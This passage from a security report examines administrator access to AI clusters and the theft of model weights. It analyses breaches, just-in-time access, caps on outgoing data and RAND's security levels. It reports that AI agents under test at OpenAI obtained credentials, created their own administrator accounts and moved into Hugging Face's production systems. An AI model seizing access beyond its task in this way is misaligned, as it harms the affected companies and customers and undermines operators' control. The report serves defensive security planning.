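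According to OpenAI, less than 13 hours passed between the first code running in a single pod and administrative access across several clusters. The tokens that the agents obtained for the storage driver's accounts were valid for 24 hours, so waiting for them to expire would not have helped. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the attack correctly, but the alert did not reach anyone urgently enough, according to Delinea. At Hugging Face, serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. The company also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters will accept, which would limit a service account with excessive permissions even before anyone corrects its role.

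Both companies are less specific about some of the other systems. OpenAI wrote that the agents obtained credentials for several public cloud environments and for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, but did not state in its narrative which roles these credentials carried, so it is unclear from this account whether the agents could have deleted a cloud account or only read a folder in it.

The agents used only part of the access they had. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. The agents' narrow focus may have protected customers more than the access controls did. A thief who had the same signing key and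 wanted unreleased models would have had good reason to try it on other users' private files.

### Administrator rights inside OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had already become administrators of OpenAI's own Artifactory server, which supplies software packages to other machines. OpenAI used it to give agents the programs they needed for a task. Many research workloads logged in to it with one shared credential. On 26 June, agents obtained an administrator credential for the server, created their own administrator accounts, and installed extensions that let them run commands on it.

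A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Responders found the extra account on 5 July, after the server failed under the agents' activity. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

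The shared login made it hard to tell who was doing what, as the shared GitHub account had at Ubiquiti, and nobody could cut off one workload without cutting off the others. With separate logins, responders could have seen more quickly how many agents were involved.

On 13 July, agents obtained the rebuilt server's signing key. Six days later, agents in a separate test found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator token. Deleting the intruders' accounts was not enough to prevent further access, as with the signing key that Armory Castle copied from vCenter.

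This time the access spread much further. The agents became cluster administrators in the Kubernetes service that OpenAI rented from a cloud provider. They also gained tokens for three services around it:

- the secrets manager, which stores passwords and keys;
- the identity and access service, which decides what each account may do;
- the platform that automatically builds and tests software for the research environment.

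OpenAI did not list all the rights each token carried, though the names of the services suggest the exposure could have been serious. It reported one use, in which the agents created public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. These potentially exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

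OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data or its products. Its admissions about administrator access deserve considerable trust because they are detailed and embarrassing. Outsiders have less evidence to check its statements about what the agents did not reach. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and read agents' unredacted records, but their work did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The forensic reports on Okta also came from a firm that the affected company had hired.

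No court has examined the evidence. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A prosecution could compel documents that neither company has published. Prosecutors would also have to address intent, since OpenAI says nobody there meant the agents to attack anyone.

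### Stolen credentials for AI services

Attackers who steal credentials may also find keys to AI services, such as the OpenAI tokens found on exposed Ray clusters. These keys do not normally give administrator access.

A typical key for an AI service lets a program send requests to a model at the owner's expense. A thief can run up a large bill with it and may be able to read some of the owner's stored data, but cannot download the model's weights. A credential for the cluster where a company trains its own model could be far more dangerous. One key with the wrong role can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, as Hugging Face's connector credential showed. A total for stolen AI credentials is therefore of little use unless it counts service keys and cluster credentials separately.

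### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

No public case appears to show an intruder or employee stealing a model's weights through an administrator account. The thefts that OpenAI and Hugging Face described involved datasets, source code and credentials. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights after the incident, writing that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (OpenAI, 2026). It did this to stop people from running a model that had behaved dangerously, and the lockdown is not a sign that somebody had copied the model.

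Some model weights have leaked without the leaker needing administrator access, because the company had already supplied them to outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In early 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French company, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

The lack of a reported theft of model weights through an administrator account is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing stops working. An administrator may also have a routine reason to move the files, such as making a backup, and can often delete the logs afterwards. A long intrusion can outlast the victim's records of how it began, as happened in the BRICKSTORM espionage campaign.

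A company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. Laws that require companies to report breaches mostly concern personal data, and model weights are trade secrets. In July 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners.

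The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no model weights have been stolen. If each theft had a one in four chance of becoming public within a few years, there would be a 56% chance that two thefts both stayed secret for that long, and about a 24% chance that five did. Nobody knows the true chance of disclosure, and it must differ greatly between thieves. A theft will probably become known if the criminal demands a ransom or posts the weights online, so the lack of reports is better evidence against thefts of that kind. A government that wants to study or run a rival's model has no reason to reveal that it has a copy.

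## What the cases imply for administrator access to an AI cluster

There is no public case of stolen weights to study, so a company planning the defences of its AI cluster has to learn from breaches of other systems. Nine of those breaches are documented in enough detail to judge how each of six controls would have changed them. The answers in the table are judgements that assume the victim had that one control working and the attacker kept to the same plan. "Limits inside the tool" covers restrictions on what an account can do after login. A cap on outgoing data limits how much one account or connection can take out in a given time, over the network or on a USB drive.

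| Case and deciding fact | Phishing-resistant login | Just-in-time access | Multi-party approval | Limits inside the tool | Logs outside the administrator's reach | Caps on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013: own account, removable media | No effect | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | No effect | Slowed |
| Twitter, 2020: relayed staff logins | Stopped | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | No effect | No effect |
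| Ubiquiti, 2020: administrator's own access | No effect | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | No effect | Slowed |
| Okta through Sitel, 2022: hijacked live session | No effect | No effect | Slowed | Slowed | No effect | No effect |
| Uber, 2022: push approval, then (by the intruder's account) the vault | Stopped | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | No effect | No effect |
| Okta support, 2023: session tokens in uploaded files | No effect | No effect | Slowed | Stopped | No effect | No effect |
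| Opexus, 2025: account left open after dismissal | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed | No effect | No effect |
| BeyondTrust and vCenter, 2026: zero-days | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slowed | No effect |
| Hugging Face, 2026: service accounts with excessive rights | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slowed | No effect | No effect |

### Entries open to dispute

Security keys would have stopped only two of the nine attacks. But this sample understates their value, because three of the attackers were insiders, who log in with their own keys.

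The second approver that New York's regulator wanted at Twitter is rated only "slowed" because the hackers held several logins and might have approved their own requests. On a cluster, the approver should come from a different team than the requester, so that one round of phone calls is less likely to trick them both.

The same rating overstates how much approval by a colleague would have helped at Sitel. Sitel's staff opened the accounts of 366 Okta customers in five days, or about 73 a day, and a colleague who had to approve each one would soon have approved them out of habit. The security-key check that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended for each sensitive transaction would probably have worked better.

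Just-in-time access could have stopped Muneeb Akhter at Opexus, depending on whether he had an active grant when he was dismissed. If he had received three two-hour grants in a 40-hour week, there would have been a 15% chance that one was active at that moment. If none was active, he would have had to request administrator rights after losing his job.

The column on logs looks bleak because it covers the attack and not the investigation. Protected logs would have helped the investigation at Ubiquiti. They would probably also have shortened the BeyondTrust intrusions, where the attackers deleted logs, but only if somebody had read them. Even protected logs can't contain what a system never recorded. *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's Mandiant, points out that vCenter does not send commands typed in its underlying operating system to a remote log.

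Almost nothing helps in the BeyondTrust row because the intruders controlled the machine that enforced the rules. Carrera describes the same problem in vCenter, where the built-in firewall is managed through the appliance it protects, so an intruder with stolen administrator credentials can switch the firewall off. A cluster's login rules, approvals and caps therefore belong on equipment that the cluster's administrators do not manage.

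Limits inside the tool would have helped in eight of the nine cases. Hugging Face is the least certain of the eight. Narrower roles for the storage driver and the shared connector would have closed the routes the agents took there, but there were several hundred agents, and they might have found another route.

### A hypothetical example: forty administrators

Suppose an AI company has forty administrators with standing privilege over its cluster. Each account carries full rights for all 8,760 hours of the year, for a total of 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 account-hours. If the company moves to just-in-time access and each administrator receives three two-hour grants a week, the total falls to 40 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 12,480 account-hours, about one twenty-eighth as many.

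The change helps a lot against a thief who tries a stolen password at a random moment and can't get a request approved, because the account would have active rights only about one time in 28. But an intruder on an administrator's laptop can wait until the rights are active. At Sitel the intruder needed only 25 minutes in a session that the engineer had already opened, and a two-hour grant is almost five times as long. Mandiant's median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days, long enough for each of the forty administrators to receive six grants. Shorter grants would force the intruder to work faster, but the rights would still be active whenever the administrator is at work.

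The calculation also leaves out software. Suppose the cluster has ten service accounts with nearly an administrator's rights, as Hugging Face's storage driver had. Their access is continuous, so they add 87,600 hours of access a year, seven times as many as the forty people after the change. A company that counted only people would report a 96% reduction, but the reduction would be 77% with the service accounts included.

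### A hypothetical example: one terabyte of weights

The second example is a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. This is a modest size, because the American research organisation RAND assumed in its report on securing model weights (RAND, 2024) that leading models take up terabytes. Copying the weights out takes about 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection and about 93 days over one capped at 1 Mbit/s.

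A company can base its cap on transfer speed on how long it expects to take to find an intruder. If it expects to take 30 days, dividing 8 trillion bits by the 2.59 million seconds in that period gives a cap of about 3 Mbit/s. An intruder who starts copying on the first day would then need the full 30 days to finish.

Thirty days may be too short for the attackers an AI company fears most. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intrusion lasted 122 days, which would require a cap of about 0.76 Mbit/s. The BRICKSTORM campaign's average of 393 days would require a cap of about 0.24 Mbit/s. These caps include a margin, because intruders spend some of that time finding the weights.

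But the thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. At 3 Mbit/s, copying out 100 gigabytes would take about three days, so the cap would have to drop to 0.3 Mbit/s to make the theft take 30 days.

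A cap works because weights are unusually large, so it does little to protect anything smaller. At a limit of 3 Mbit/s, the 731 MB private file that agents downloaded from Hugging Face would transfer in about half an hour, and a list of passwords would transfer almost at once.

If a single administrator can raise the limit back to 10 Gbit/s, anyone who takes over that administrator's account can copy the weights out in only 13 minutes. RAND's fourth level addresses this with hardware limits, such as cables that cannot carry more data. A company that sets the cap in software should require two people who do not administer the cluster to approve any change, and should alert a third. It also has to control other routes, such as the removable media Snowden used, which a network limit would not have slowed. The cap also does not protect copies stored outside the cluster, and the speaker in *Security*,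 a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

### How this compares with RAND's advice

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted its recommendations into five security levels. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible".

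Several of RAND's recommendations would have mattered in the nine cases. At RAND's second level, users should touch a security key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. This would probably have blocked the Sitel intruder, but just-in-time access would not have. At the fourth level, changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours. RAND reasons that an attacker who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The Twitter hackers could similarly have approved their own requests.

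RAND's third level also limits the number of people with access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface with capped output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. The breaches suggest that a company should also count the people who can change the list of those with access, including administrators who are not on it but can get a researcher's access by resetting her login or starting a job under her identity.

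Allowances for individual users have the same weakness. RAND suggests that each researcher could take out 1 GB a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An administrator who could use all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for the 100 GB that might be enough. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total. RAND proposes a total of less than 1% of the weights' size a year, but 50 full allowances would add up to 60%.

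RAND's experts disagreed strongly about capping outgoing data, and a rough calculation shows why. At the fourth level, RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves a protected area each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A user who receives 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second uses roughly 450 bytes a second, so the cap would allow only three or four users at once. An operator could spread a public service over many protected machines, each with its own cap, but someone who administered all of them could collect a different part of the weights from each. A strict cap is more practical where a company trains or stores models than where it serves customers. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

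Experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware and runs only audited and signed code. An administrator with root on the machine would then see encrypted data, whereas in the situation NIST described, whoever administers the cluster can reach everything stored on it. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production, and the versions for graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. Confidential computing would also give the people who sign the approved code as much power as administrators have now.

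RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 ways to attack these insights, which are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so a cap on outgoing data is nearly useless for protecting them. For these insights, an administrator who can read everyone's files is more dangerous than one who can only reach the weights. Snowden used this kind of access to search his colleagues' network drives.

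### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two controls similar to those in the worked examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. The company had also set "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. It hoped to lower these limits until it would be very difficult for an intruder to remove the weights before being caught, but it gave no figure. To set the limits, it had already had to work out how data left its systems.

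In the same document, Anthropic does not claim that its security standard protects against most cluster administrators. It defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and it places such insiders out of scope along with hackers working for states. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so any administrator of those systems meets it. Two-party approval still applies to these insiders. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as future work, so in May 2025 some people or systems could still get round the rules.

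OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* had earlier described similar rules, under which anyone who wanted access to storage containing weights needed approval from several people, and the permission expired. In July 2026, a leftover key nevertheless helped AI agents become administrators of a research cluster at OpenAI. The incident shows that strict rules for granting access to people can leave another way to gain access, though it does not show that the agents could read any weights.

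OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its most capable models without explaining them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and arranged its networks so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. The company was still improving its collection of security logs. The post does not give the number of remaining administrators or the amount of data that can leave.

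Carrera's guide is Google's advice to companies that run VMware, and it does not describe how Google protects its own models. Some of the advice would suit an AI cluster. Administrators would work from computers used only for that work, and a vault would enter their passwords so that malware on the target system could not capture the passwords as they typed them. Carrera would also take away ordinary administrators' right to copy or export virtual machines and reserve it for emergencies.

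### What outsiders have checked

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account includes independent evidence on whether one administrator could get the model weights out. Auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's new controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds general certificates such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It hires people to test its systems by attacking them, but its 2025 report does not include their results. OpenAI's August posts cite no outside review of its weight protections.

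The NSA's experience is a good reason to want that evidence, because auditors found that the agency had not made the cut in privileged users that it reported. A company's own count of its privileged users can be wrong even if nobody lied.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reports can contain awkward admissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi outlines the August 2026 edition and includes "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". But reviewing a report does not test the cluster itself. Anthropic also removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's plans, partly to avoid helping attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent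 analysis, notes that Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments".

It is reasonable to keep the details secret, but the verdict can still be public. RAND recommends giving an outside team employees' credentials and, at its fourth level, running software that constantly tries to send itself out of the protected area. An auditor could go further by using an administrator's account to try to remove a decoy file as large as the weights, then publishing only how far the attempt got and how soon anyone noticed.

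### Which control to build first

Supporters of central vaults and gateways argue that the other controls depend on them. A company can't cap traffic through an exit it has forgotten, or require approval for copying weights it doesn't know it has. RAND similarly says that a company has to gather the copies of its weights in a few monitored systems before many other protections are possible. A gateway is also a convenient place to require approvals and measure outgoing data. But the BeyondTrust attacks exposed how these systems concentrate risk, which is a reason to have different people run the gateway, on separate machines.

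Others would rather remove human access altogether. An employee who has no access can't be tricked or bribed into misusing it, and at least six of the nine attacks depended on a person's login. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need the file containing its weights. RAND outlines an interface that accepts a researcher's inputs, returns the model's results and sends back the corrections used in training, without letting her read the weights.

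When people stop doing this work, software takes it over and needs rights of its own. At Hugging Face, such rights led to administrator access. Increasingly, this software is AI models. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Agents at OpenAI have already created administrator accounts for themselves, so moving rights from people to models may replace one insider risk with another.

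The case for faster detection is that barriers eventually fail, as vCenter's login did, and even a simple automatic message can expose an intruder, as at 1Password and Cloudflare. Colleagues can also raise the alarm. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

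Detection alone is too slow to prevent the theft of model weights. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up suspicious behaviour by a model, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An hour would have been a very fast response in most of the nine cases. But in an hour, an uncapped 10 Gbit/s connection can carry 4.5 terabytes, while one capped at 3 Mbit/s can carry 1.35 gigabytes. A cluster therefore needs a bandwidth cap as well as fast detection, because a cap without detection only delays the theft.

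For a company starting from scratch, this favours finding and capping the exits from the cluster first, which requires at least a basic gateway. The company should start cutting back the rights of service accounts at the same time, because excessive permissions take many months to fix, judging by Verizon's figures. Narrower rights would also have helped at Hugging Face, where the controls on people would not have. The company can then remove most human access as researchers get interfaces they can work with.

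### The costs

Approvals take little time on an ordinary day. At five minutes each, the 120 weekly grants in the first example take ten hours of approvers' time a week. Delays matter more during a fault. If 10,000 chips stand idle for 20 minutes while an engineer waits for permission to make a repair, the company loses more than 3,300 chip-hours.

Restrictions on the weights also slow research. RAND acknowledges that much existing work relies on full access to the weights and would break the rules of its third level. This includes popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, some of which safety researchers use. These researchers could work in an isolated room instead, but RAND says this costs more and is harder to offer to many people.

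In 2026, stronger security for OpenAI's research systems caused what the company called "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that one large training run did not restart until 28 August. Monitoring alone required roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Most of these measures were meant to contain AI models, so the figures don't show how much expense or delay tighter rules for administrators would cause by themselves.

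Strict controls can also lock out the people who need to repair a system. Carrera describes companies whose vCenter checks administrators' logins against a directory running on virtual machines that vCenter manages. If an attacker encrypts those machines, the administrators can't log in to restore them and have to repair the servers one at a time. RAND's fifth level carries a more severe risk because it forbids any way to recover a lost encryption key. A company that loses the only key to an encrypted copy of the weights loses that copy too.

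An emergency account reduces these dangers but brings back standing privilege. In the example of the forty administrators, one such account would be usable for 8,760 hours a year and would raise the total after the reform by 70%. In vCenter the obvious candidate is the built-in superuser, which Carrera says does not support modern multi-factor login, so he recommends keeping its password in a vault. But the vault often runs on the servers that vCenter controls, so the company also needs a sealed copy elsewhere that requires two people to open and triggers an alarm when opened.
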